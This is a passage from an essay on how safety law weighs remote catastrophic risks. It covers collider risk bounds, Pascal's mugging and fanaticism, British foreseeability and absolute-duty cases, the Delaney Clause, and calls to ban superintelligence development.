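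The bound for a single machine can also change enormously with the assumptions behind it. Dar and colleagues considered ALICE, an LHC experiment that would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy. On their strictest assumptions, far fewer comparable collisions occur in nature, so the bound is about 53,000 times weaker than RHIC's, or roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. That would make the spending limit £85 trillion. But if iron nuclei produce strangelets as readily as lead nuclei do, natural collisions between iron nuclei count too. The bound then becomes about 100 billion times stronger, and the spending limit falls to £850.

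Whether to use an upper bound on the risk or an estimate of it depends on the claim. The physicists had said that natural evidence alone showed RHIC was safe, and Kent was right to test that claim using the highest probability of disaster the evidence allowed. The balancing test requires an estimate of how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. Using an upper bound as that estimate would make dutyholders pay large sums only because nobody had found better evidence.

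A reasonable assessor would combine the bounds with the theoretical arguments, since both lower the estimated probability of the disaster. Kent warns that they are not independent, because a mistake in the theory could also undermine the calculation of the bound. HSE's advice to use cautious inputs would move the assessor's estimate some way towards the bound, but HSE does not specify how far.

Kent wanted more research before RHIC started. Research could have lowered the bound on the risk without making the collider any safer. It could be a safeguard only if it might reveal a danger and lead the laboratory to change or cancel the experiment, so it had to be done before the collider started.

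### The LHC in court

The next scare concerned black holes. Some theories predicted that the LHC might create microscopic ones. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but critics asked whether anyone could be sure. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered them in 2008. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe their case as three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

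- Several theories imply that such black holes would decay quickly.
- Stable black holes from the LHC could be dangerous, while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, only if they could rapidly lose their electric charge. Current physics suggests that they could not.
- Stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

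Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

Opponents went to court in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity there under a treaty. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped fund the LHC. They argued that the National Environmental Policy Act required the government to prepare an environmental impact statement.

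In 2008 Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v US Department of Energy* without ruling on whether the risk was acceptable. She found that the court lacked jurisdiction because the US government's role in the project was too small for the Act to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. Even if Sancho and Wagner had won, the Act would only have required a pause while officials wrote the statement.

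Johnson considered how a court could decide that question. The court would first need the power to stop an activity merely because it was unreasonably dangerous, before anyone was hurt. American courts rarely do this, but Johnson found a precedent from 1946, three years before Edwards. A railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that supported the ground above its mine. The trial judge refused an injunction because it would cost the company far more than it would help the railway, and because a fatal landslide would require a coincidence. An appeal court reversed the decision.

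Johnson argues that the usual analysis for a preliminary injunction "begins to unravel" when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. The judge cannot easily check the physics, and every expert has a stake in the outcome, through either a career in science or a fear of dying. Johnson suggests examining whether the theory might be defective or the scientific work faulty, and whether the people involved were credulous, careless or biased.

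A judge could have considered that Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, which planned its own experiment with heavy nuclei. The judge could also have considered the physicist Francesco Calogero's complaint that many of his colleagues cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Johnson's questions help a judge decide how far to trust a safety review, but they do not produce a probability, so a judge who found a review biased would still not know how much the laboratory should sacrifice.

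### The chance of a flawed safety argument

Ord and colleagues offer a way to turn such doubts into numbers. A safety review gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

The chance of catastrophe is (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

The second part sets a minimum for the credible risk, however small the first part is. Suppose the estimate in a review is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the review's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the full probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the review's estimate.

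Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also count about 30 steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left a reaction out of their model.

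The RHIC reviews also gave too much weight to the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. But their corrected bound on the risk, less than one in a trillion a year, was stronger than the one from Dar and colleagues. The episode shows that experts can miss a gap in a safety argument, though such a gap doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

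Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low chance without a substantive argument.

The weak point of the method is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is one in a million, which means 6,500 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive. A disproportion factor of ten then gives a spending limit of £87 billion. If the chance is instead one in a billion, the minimum risk implied by possible mistakes supports a limit of only £87,000. Physicists can defend a very low number, because finding an error in a proof that strangelets are impossible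 would not make strangelets likely. The method is therefore better for discrediting a risk estimate such as 1 in 10⁴⁰ than for producing a new one.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. In the black-hole review, for example, several separate mistakes would have to occur together for its conclusion to be wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger. They reject the objection that their reasoning would prohibit everything. The same objection arises in the philosophical debate about tiny probabilities.

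### Why the method works less well for AI

The collider reviewers could use billions of years of natural particle collisions with the Moon and stars to bound the risk. AI has no such record, so we can't bound its risk in the same way.

Most specialists also agreed that the colliders were safe, and the colliders' main critics questioned the strength of the evidence more than they predicted disaster. AI researchers disagreed much more about AI risk in AI Impacts' surveys. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster "very far from tiny", and argues that risk managers often have to rely on expert judgement because they have nothing better.

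Allowing for a flawed argument therefore matters less for the survey estimates than it did for RHIC, because adding one in a million to the 2023 median of 5% makes no practical difference. But allowing for a flawed argument would matter a great deal if an AI company claimed to have shown that its system had only a one in a billion chance of causing extinction.

The surveys also ask for estimates, not upper bounds. If the 5% were entirely a risk of extinction, it would mean 400 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Someone defending RHIC could answer Kent that 120 expected deaths was only an upper bound. An AI developer cannot give that answer and would have to argue that the researchers' judgement is wrong.

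## Pascal's mugging and objections to an unlimited factor

If a regulator sets no limit on the disproportion factor or on the amount of harm it counts, even a threat that is almost certainly false can seem to justify any cost. With a collider disaster, physicists could at least put an upper bound on the probability.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. A mugger stops Blaise Pascal but has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so he refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, but Pascal still refuses because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

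The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a 1 followed by 15 zeros). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

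Pascal loses his wallet because he values every extra day of life as much as the one before, with no maximum. Nothing in the deal is infinite, so the problem remains even for someone who rejects unlimited harms like the one in Weitzman's dismal theorem. In the original version, by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people (EA Forum, *Pascal's mugging*), which is closer to a safety regulator's problem.

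### A mugging under the balancing test

Suppose a stranger tells a company that a disaster will happen unless it buys his £1 billion device. The company puts the chance that he is right at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The table uses HSE's 2003 value of a life and a disproportion factor of ten.

| Deaths the stranger threatens | Spending limit |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | £10.70 |
| 10¹⁷ | £134 million |
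| 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | £1 billion |
| 10²⁰ | £134 billion |

The stranger cannot get his £1 billion just by threatening everyone alive. He has to add imaginary or future victims, or persuade the regulator to raise the factor to about 935 million. Preventing the mugging therefore requires limits on both the factor and the number of victims.

Pascal refused the second offer because he thought a larger promise was less likely to be kept, and this reasoning is also a partial defence. If a threat to ten times as many people is always at least ten times less likely to be true, the expected deaths never increase as the threat grows. Baumann (2009) points out that Bostrom's mugger gets round this by naming the prize only after Pascal has committed to a probability. A regulator can insist on hearing the whole threat before assigning a probability, but nothing guarantees that a reasonable probability will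 always fall as fast as the threat grows.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Philosophers call Pascal's way of choosing "fanaticism", the view that a large enough prize or loss, however improbable, outweighs any certain modest good. The usual objection is that this is absurd, because a fanatical regulator with a fixed budget would stop preventing ordinary deaths and spend everything on the largest catastrophe anyone could describe.

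*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) agrees that fanaticism seems absurd but argues that rejecting it is worse. In its example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy mosquito nets that are certain to save one life or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Wilkinson distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good warning to regulators, but they show only that people neglect risks large enough to matter, and it may still be right to treat a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ as zero.

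The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we can ignore tiny probabilities because we live only once. In his view, expected value is a good guide when people repeat a gamble often enough for the wins and losses to average out, but nobody lives long enough to do that with a very long shot. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so the averaging can happen across people. But if each of the 8 billion people on Earth took a separate gamble with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of winning, the chance that anyone would win would be less than one in a million. Wilkinson's reply therefore works only if there are far more decision-makers, and he suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many.

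Wilkinson's positive arguments are stronger. Suppose someone would give up saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some vast number, but would not give up saving 1,000 lives for the same chance of saving any number. Multiplying every number of lives in the first choice by 1,000 then reverses this person's preference. Wilkinson finds that inconsistent, because the thousandth life is worth as much as the first.

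The person could avoid the inconsistency by refusing the gamble no matter how small the certain benefit is. But then there must be two almost equal probabilities such that no benefit at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher probability. Wilkinson considers this just as absurd.

He also revives an old argument about ancient Egypt. If there is a maximum to how much good or harm can count, the importance of saving a life today depends on how close everything that has ever happened has already brought the world to that maximum. A regulator deciding whether a chemical plant needs a blast wall might therefore first have to study plagues in ancient Egypt.

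These are serious problems for a theory of what makes the world better. They are less serious for safety law, because a legislature can decide which harms a company must count without claiming that the others do not matter.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem does not come only from multiplying probabilities by values. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each later ticket offers ten times as many years as the one before, at 0.999 times the probability.

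| Trades made | Years of happy life promised | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny extra risk. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

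- A reckless theory prefers a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize to any certain good. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory sometimes rejects a slightly riskier gamble however much larger its prize is.
- A non-transitive theory can rank each ticket above the one before it without ranking the last above the first.

We can build the same sequence from harms. It starts with one certain death, followed by a 99.9% chance of ten deaths, and so on. Each prospect seems worse than the previous one. Unless we are timid or give up transitivity, we must conclude that a 1 in 5 × 10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ deaths is worse than one certain death.

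But a regulator who counts only living people cannot take that many steps. After nine steps the accident would kill a billion people with a probability of 99.1%, and there are not enough people for another tenfold increase. If this regulator compares expected deaths, a chance of extinction below 1 in 8 billion is never worse than one certain death. If the regulator also counts the 10¹⁷ future lives from the collider dispute, that threshold falls to about 1 in 10¹⁷. The paradox is therefore a practical problem for the balancing test only when the number of possible victims is unlimited.

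Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite value. Someone who prefers a small chance of a huge finite prize to any certain good should prefer the same chance of an infinite prize even more. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is almost certain infinite value is impossible. If its members were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a finite utopia.

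*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, a 2024 blog post, responds to Pascal's mugging by arguing that people can rationally set formal decision theory aside when enormous values make it give bad results, since humans managed without it for most of their history. British practice already allows for this, since ONR treats the ALARP comparison as primarily qualitative. But a regulator who abandons the calculation still has to give a company a reason for requiring one safeguard and not another.

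### The paralysis objection

The paralysis objection is that some precautionary rules cannot be obeyed at all, whereas a fanatical rule demands too much but might still be possible to obey. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson considered a rule that prohibits any activity that could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Applied to greenhouse gases, the rule requires governments to cut emissions. But the cuts could conceivably cause an economic collapse and then a nuclear war, so the rule also prohibits them.

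Cass Sunstein similarly argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that a strong precautionary principle forbids the steps it requires. For example, regulators who keep a possibly dangerous drug off the market may leave patients to die of the disease it treats.

Precautions against AI can face the same objection. Suppose a government created an agency with the power to shut down every AI developer in the world. The agency could conceivably use that power to establish a tyranny that nobody could remove, which would be a form of permanent disempowerment. A rule against anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe would prohibit both the AI and the agency.

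Pascal's wager holds that people should believe in God because heaven is infinitely good. Manson compared his argument to a familiar reply, that another god might exist who punishes believers. Bostrom's Pascal might likewise meet a second mugger who will take away his happy days if he pays the first. This possibility weakens the case for paying, but its probability is unlikely to exactly equal the probability that the first mugger will keep his promise. If the stakes have no limit, even a minute difference between the two probabilities is enough to determine whether Pascal should pay.

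A regulator can avoid paralysis by comparing the total probability of catastrophe with and without the safeguard. If a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, but has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction itself, the total falls to about 0.6%, so the regulator should require it. This works even if extinction is infinitely bad and dividing the cost by the benefit makes no sense. But in that case no finite cost could count against the safeguard, so the regulator avoids a contradictory rule but has to accept an unlimited disproportion factor.

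Sunstein proposed a narrower rule in his 2006 paper on irreversible and catastrophic risks. He argued that when the worst case is catastrophic, regulators should take special precautions even if they cannot estimate its probability reliably, while still considering what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. His rule allows a margin of safety, much like a disproportion factor above one, but gives no formula for its size.

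The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a broader precautionary principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be consistent: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Regulators should then choose the less costly of the consistent precautions. He also requires scientific evidence that the harm is plausible. Climate change meets this requirement because physics explains how greenhouse gases warm the planet, but the claim that an emissions treaty could lead to nuclear war is speculation.

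Steel's conditions work well against Manson's example. They are harder to apply to the agency with power over every AI developer, because there is plenty of historical evidence that governments abuse concentrated power. The consistency condition might rule out that agency but allow a weaker one whose decisions courts could overturn.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest remedy for Pascal's mugging is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. It would defeat the mugger's argument, but any particular threshold is hard to justify. HSE's broadly acceptable level of about one in a million a year is an obvious candidate, but the legal duty to reduce risk still applies below it.

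One argument for ignoring probabilities below some threshold is that people cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any reasonable rule must tolerate small errors. If they may ignore a probability of zero, they may also ignore one slightly above it. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would then apply to the new threshold, allowing people to ignore a probability twice as large, then three times as large, and eventually any probability, however large.

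A dutyholder could also evade the threshold by splitting a risk. Suppose a developer's system has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing extinction, and the regulator ignores anything below 1 in 10 million. The developer lists 20 ways this could happen, each with a probability of 1 in 20 million. Every item falls below the threshold, so the developer reports no risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that groups outcomes by how extreme they are. The regulator would ask for the total probability of an accident at least as bad as extinction, which is 1 in 1 million however the developer divides it. But like HSE's limits, this version could still miss a large risk made up of small contributions from many companies.

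The better version also treats risks on either side of the threshold very differently. With a threshold of 1 in a million, a chance of extinction slightly below it would only break ties, while a chance of one death slightly above it would count in full. Even with the threshold, a large enough harm whose probability is just above it can still justify any finite cost.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

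A regulator could instead set a maximum for the value of the harm, as Nordhaus did. The simplest way is to count only the people now alive, which limits the number of victims without making any death count for less. But if the maximum has to hold for any number of victims, each extra death must eventually count for less than the one before.

Suppose the badness of N deaths is N ÷ (N + 1 billion), which approaches 1 as N grows but never reaches it. Killing a billion people scores 0.5 and killing 8 billion scores 0.89. A 50% chance of extinction then scores about 0.44, so it counts as less bad than the certain death of a billion people, even though it means four times as many expected deaths. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible.

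A regulator who is unsure whether harm has a maximum may not escape fanaticism either. If the regulator combines competing moral theories by their expected utility, even a tiny degree of belief in a reckless theory is enough to make the regulator's decisions reckless. Beckstead and Thomas mention the option of following only the theory one finds most likely, but a regulator who did so would ignore even a 49% chance of being wrong.

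### Reasonable foreseeability

British law has another remedy. It requires some reason to believe in the danger before weighing its cost. Under the main safety statute, the prosecution must first prove that the employer exposed people to a risk. The burden of proof shifts to the employer only after that, according to Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011).

The courts do not require proof that anyone was actually in danger. In R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum (1993), inspectors had found Legionnaires' disease bacteria in the museum's cooling system. The prosecution did not have to show that passers-by had inhaled them, because "risk" means the possibility of danger. Taken alone, that definition might cover the mugger's threat, since almost anything is possible. But in the 2008 case, Lord Hope excluded trivial or fanciful risks and said that the law was concerned with material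 risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against.

The Court of Appeal considered foreseeability in 2011, when it dismissed appeals by Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia. A Tangerine employee had died after becoming trapped in a jelly-bean machine, as the New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) reports. Veolia's workers were picking litter beside a dual carriageway when a lorry hit their van. Veal, a solicitor whose firm acted in the cases, explains in *Controlled risks* that the court made foreseeability part of deciding whether a material risk exists. Lord Justice Hughes added that it is difficult to see how an employer could practicably avoid an unforeseeable danger.

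This does not excuse employers who fail to look for danger. Hughes said they have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". The prosecution also does not have to show that the employer could have foreseen the exact accident. The court described the risks in general terms, such as being trapped in a machine or hit by a vehicle. This makes the legal filter harder to evade than a numerical threshold, because a company cannot exclude a risk by dividing it into 20 unlikely sequences of events.

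The existence of a foreseeable risk is an objective question of fact, so an employer's own opinion does not settle it either. The Court of Appeal held this in *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024). The company had sent workers to dig up a repair clamp on a petrol pipeline that it suspected was leaking, and had left the petrol at a pressure of about 55 bar. The leak turned out to be a drip, and the company argued that the risk had been hypothetical. The court disagreed and upheld the convictions, holding that it did not matter that senior managers had not expected a significant leak.

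Bostrom's mugger would almost certainly fail this test, because he offers no evidence except his word. But a new technology may also produce no evidence of danger before its first disaster. Lawyers have not set a probability threshold for "fanciful" either, so the test gives little guidance about a remote danger that rests on sound science.

### Whether the objections reach AI

People who put the risk from AI at several per cent can reply to the mugging comparison that their probability is not tiny. At the AI researchers' median of 5%, extinction would be about as likely as rolling a total of 11 with two dice. A person does not have to be a fanatic to take precautions against odds like that, and any remedy for the mugging that ignores only tiny probabilities would still take this risk into account.

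Sceptics answer that the 5% is not evidence. Pascal also named a probability when the mugger pressed him, and he based it only on a feeling. The comparison is only partly fair, because the survey respondents study AI and many gave their estimates without anyone trying to sell them a safeguard. Critics can also examine the proposed mechanisms for a catastrophe. The estimates are therefore some evidence that the danger is not fanciful, even if they measure it poorly.

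Sceptics also argue that even if the total risk is 5%, one safeguard may remove only a minute share of it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses such a probability in a new dialogue. The mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint, arguing from the minute but realistic chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's future. With a factor of ten and 8 billion lives at stake, buying the £5 pint would be compulsory if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 21 quadrillion.

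The EA Forum article defends some causes against the charge of mugging by comparing them with voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but most people do not think voters are being mugged. The probability of making a difference is small for a different reason in each case. The mugger's powers are almost certainly imaginary, so it would not help if a million people paid him. An election is real, but one vote is only a small part of it, and a million votes can easily change the result.

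A regulator should apply any probability threshold to the total risk, not to each safeguard's effect on it. If the total risk were 5% and each safeguard lowered it by 1 in 10 million, 500,000 safeguards would together eliminate it. A regulator who ignored every effect smaller than 1 in a million would require none of them.

This reply works only if the safeguard helps. With a factor of ten, a £10 million audit of an AI system would be compulsory if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 11 billion, or one part in 535 million of a 5% risk. Nobody could measure such a small effect or even be sure of its direction. An audit might find a dangerous flaw, or it might give the developer a false sense of security, which was one of Lord Reid's objections to a precaution in Marshall v Gotham. If the two effects are equally likely and equally large, the expected benefit is zero, and multiplying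 it by any disproportion factor still gives zero.

Under the legal test, foreseeability depends on the danger from the activity, not on how much a particular precaution would reduce it. A developer therefore could not call extinction fanciful merely because one audit would do little to prevent it. The developer could still argue that the audit was not reasonably practicable, but it would have to prove this, and saying that nobody knows whether the audit works would be a weak defence if the developer could find out by running a cheap trial of the audit.

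## Duties without a cost limit: a grinding wheel, food additives and superintelligence

A regulator who dismisses the mugger can still believe that a credible risk of extinction justifies any cost. That belief amounts to an infinite disproportion factor, which turns a duty to reduce the risk into a duty not to create it.

### How an infinite factor becomes a ban

The balancing test applies to any measure that lowers a risk. Not carrying on the activity is one such measure, and it always removes the whole of the activity's own risk. Suppose an activity is worth £1 trillion to its operator and has a probability p of killing 8 billion people. At £2 million a life, those deaths come to £16,000 trillion, so the operator may carry on only if

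£1 trillion > disproportion factor × p × £16,000 trillion.

Rearranging this gives the highest probability of extinction at which the operator may continue.

| Disproportion factor | Highest permitted chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 16 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 16 billion |
| Infinite | Zero |

If the activity were worth more, every limit except the last would rise. With any finite factor, the operator may continue if the risk is small enough, but an infinite factor makes the duty ban every activity whose risk is not exactly zero. This is stricter than the rule for the intolerable region, where regulators forbid an activity because its risk is high.

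An infinite factor would oblige an operator to buy every safeguard that lowered the risk at all, even if, as the operator might object, safety law regulates only how to run an activity and not whether to run it. Another safeguard is nearly always available, such as a second inspector to check the first. HSE ignores a dutyholder's ability to pay, so the operator would have to keep spending until it ran out of money and had to stop the activity.

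### When stopping does not lower the total risk

The derivation includes only the activity's own risk. But if other people create the same danger, stopping one activity may leave the total risk unchanged or raise it.

If an infinite factor is applied to the total risk, people must choose whatever makes extinction least likely, and cost matters only when two options are equally safe. Suppose a careful AI developer adds 1 percentage point to the chance of extinction and its rivals add 4. If the developer stopped and the rivals carried on as before, the total would fall from 5% to 4%, so it would have to stop. If the rivals instead hired its staff, sped up and added 5.5 points, the total would rise, so the developer would have to continue, even at a loss. Applying the factor to the total also avoids the paralysis objection.

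The exception is easy to abuse, since any developer can claim to be the careful one. It can also give a bad result when everyone is honest. Suppose two developers each add 2 percentage points of risk, and if either stopped, the other would speed up and add 5. Stopping alone would raise the total from 4% to 5%, so each company, judged alone, would have to continue. But if both stopped, the risk would be zero, so a government with the authority to stop both at once would again have to ban both.

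### A grinding wheel nobody could lawfully use

In Britain, section 14(1) of the Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely. The duty had no cost limit because the section did not include the words "so far as is reasonably practicable".

In November 1951 Mr Frost, a fitter with 25 years' experience, was grinding a small piece of metal at a steelworks near Chester when he injured his thumb on the exposed part of the grindstone. The stone had a hood above and a rest below, but six or seven inches were left bare so that people could use it. The trial judge found the fencing secure because a completely covered wheel "would be no use as a machine". In the Court of Appeal's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954), Lord Justice Somervell quoted this reasoning and agreed that the employer was not liable. He added that "Parliament cannot have intended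 to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones", but the other two judges outvoted him.

The employer then appealed to the House of Lords and lost. According to LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (2018), it argued that the Act required only as much fencing as would leave the machine usable. The House of Lords law report, *John Summers & Sons Ld. Appellants; and Frost Respondent* (1955), lists "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable" among its topics.

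Even this duty applied only to dangerous parts. A case note, *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, explains that a part counted as dangerous only if it was a reasonably foreseeable cause of injury, allowing for workers who were sometimes careless. If a part was dangerous, neither the cost of fencing it nor the usefulness of the machine could excuse the employer. A regulator would have a similar rule if it used the legal filter to exclude fanciful risks and applied an infinite disproportion factor to the rest.

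British factories kept using grinding wheels. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, a minister told Parliament in March 1957 that factories using them took precautions such as guards, goggles and speed limits, and that the government had published draft regulations on fencing the wheels. In Hansard (1963), the opposition MP Niall MacDermot complained that the grindstone regulations had been "in draft for 14 years".

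MacDermot nevertheless defended absolute duties. He argued that Parliament should impose the duty first, and that ministers should then exempt employers who fitted a specified guard to a machine that nobody could fence completely. Ministers had already done this for circular saws. He wanted a similar duty to protect workers from flying fragments. When the Attorney-General challenged him to list all the machines that might throw out fragments, MacDermot said that he couldn't, and that this was why he wanted a general duty. An employer who found the duty impossible to meet could ask the ministry for an exemption.

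This is a sensible way to handle dangers that a regulator cannot list in advance, because it makes the people who understand the machine speak up. But it depends on prompt exemptions, and the grindstone case gave little reason to expect them. The Attorney-General replied that an absolute duty would make some machines "almost unworkable", and the House of Commons rejected the amendment by 180 votes to 133.

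The courts had meanwhile narrowed what the duty covered. In a 1961 case, a drill shattered and a piece entered the operator's eye. The House of Lords held that the employer had no duty to fence against this, even if it was foreseeable. MacDermot blamed the narrow reading on a misunderstanding of the section's history, so the case does not prove that judges narrow a duty because it is absolute. But after it, employers had to keep workers' hands away from a drill whatever the cost, while the section did not require them to stop its fragments.

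The Abrasive Wheels Regulations came into effect on 2 April 1971 (Hansard), 16 years after the House of Lords decided Frost's case. They required a guard over the whole wheel except the part exposed for work (Commercial Motor), which was roughly what Frost's employer had provided. By January 1973 the authorities had prosecuted 43 individuals or firms under the new rules (Hansard), so inspectors were at least willing to enforce the more lenient duty.

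For those 16 years, the absolute duty seems to have worked more as a rule about who paid for injuries than as a ban. A factory could keep its grindstone and compensate anyone it injured. A duty to prevent extinction could not work this way, because there would be no one left to compensate. It would have an effect only if it stopped the activity beforehand.

### Pesticides and the Delaney Clause

The American rule on food additives was a ban from the start. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred regulators from finding an additive safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, no matter how small the risk or how useful the additive. The clause exempted some additives to animal feed, an exception that a Justice Department memorandum on the Medical and Public Health Law Site calls the "DES proviso".

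The clause also covered pesticide residues in processed food. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that four pesticides it had approved, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, caused cancer. It left the approvals in place because it considered the risk negligible. A federal appeals court ruled in July 1992 that the clause allowed no such exception, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

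The risks were very small. The congressional auditor GAO reported that EPA generally defined a "negligible" risk as an added lifetime chance of one in a million or less. Spread over 70 years, that is about 1 in 70 million a year, far below the one in a million a year that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. Under an infinite disproportion factor, this difference would not matter.

The costs were harder to judge. A California official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers used benomyl on about 40 of the state's processed crops and trifluralin on about 36. But a spokesman for the state's farm bureau said the four chemicals were not widely used for processed foods and that farmers could probably find alternatives. When the Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1993, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* that EPA officials thought at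 least 32 pesticides might face a ban.

William Reilly, who ran EPA at the time of the ruling, made the best argument against it. He warned that farmers might replace a pesticide that posed little risk in food with a more harmful one, though he did not say this had happened. Under the Delaney Clause, regulators could consider only the risk from each additive, so they could not keep a slightly dangerous chemical to avoid a worse one. A rule that minimised the total risk would have let them.

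The clause also treated the same chemical differently in raw and processed food. A farmer might lawfully use a pesticide on tomatoes to be sold raw but not on tomatoes to be processed. EPA tried to keep the rules consistent by withdrawing approval for the raw crop as well, which extended the ban beyond what Congress had enacted.

EPA was slow to carry this out. GAO found that the agency had proposed to revoke the processed-food limits at issue in the case but had not yet revoked the matching limits for raw crops. In a notice asking for public comment, EPA described a petition challenging its raw-crop policy as illegal and unsound.

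In 1996, four years after the court had insisted on zero risk for pesticides, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause. Residues in raw and processed foods now come under one standard, a "reasonable certainty" that they will do no harm, which requires a judgement about how much certainty is enough. The Delaney Clause still applies to other food additives.

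Legislators could correct the rule because a ban on a pesticide is easy to lift. A ban on an AI system would also be easy to lift, although people would lose any benefits the system could have brought in the meantime. If a weaker rule allowed a catastrophe, no one would be left to amend the rule. This is a reason to err on the strict side, but how strict the rule is still matters.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

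In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

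Like the Delaney Clause, the statement puts no limit on what the ban may cost, but its conditions are more lenient. Scientists can agree that a project is safe without believing that its risk is zero, as they do for aircraft. The ban therefore does not need an infinite disproportion factor, and a high probability of extinction would justify it under a factor of one.

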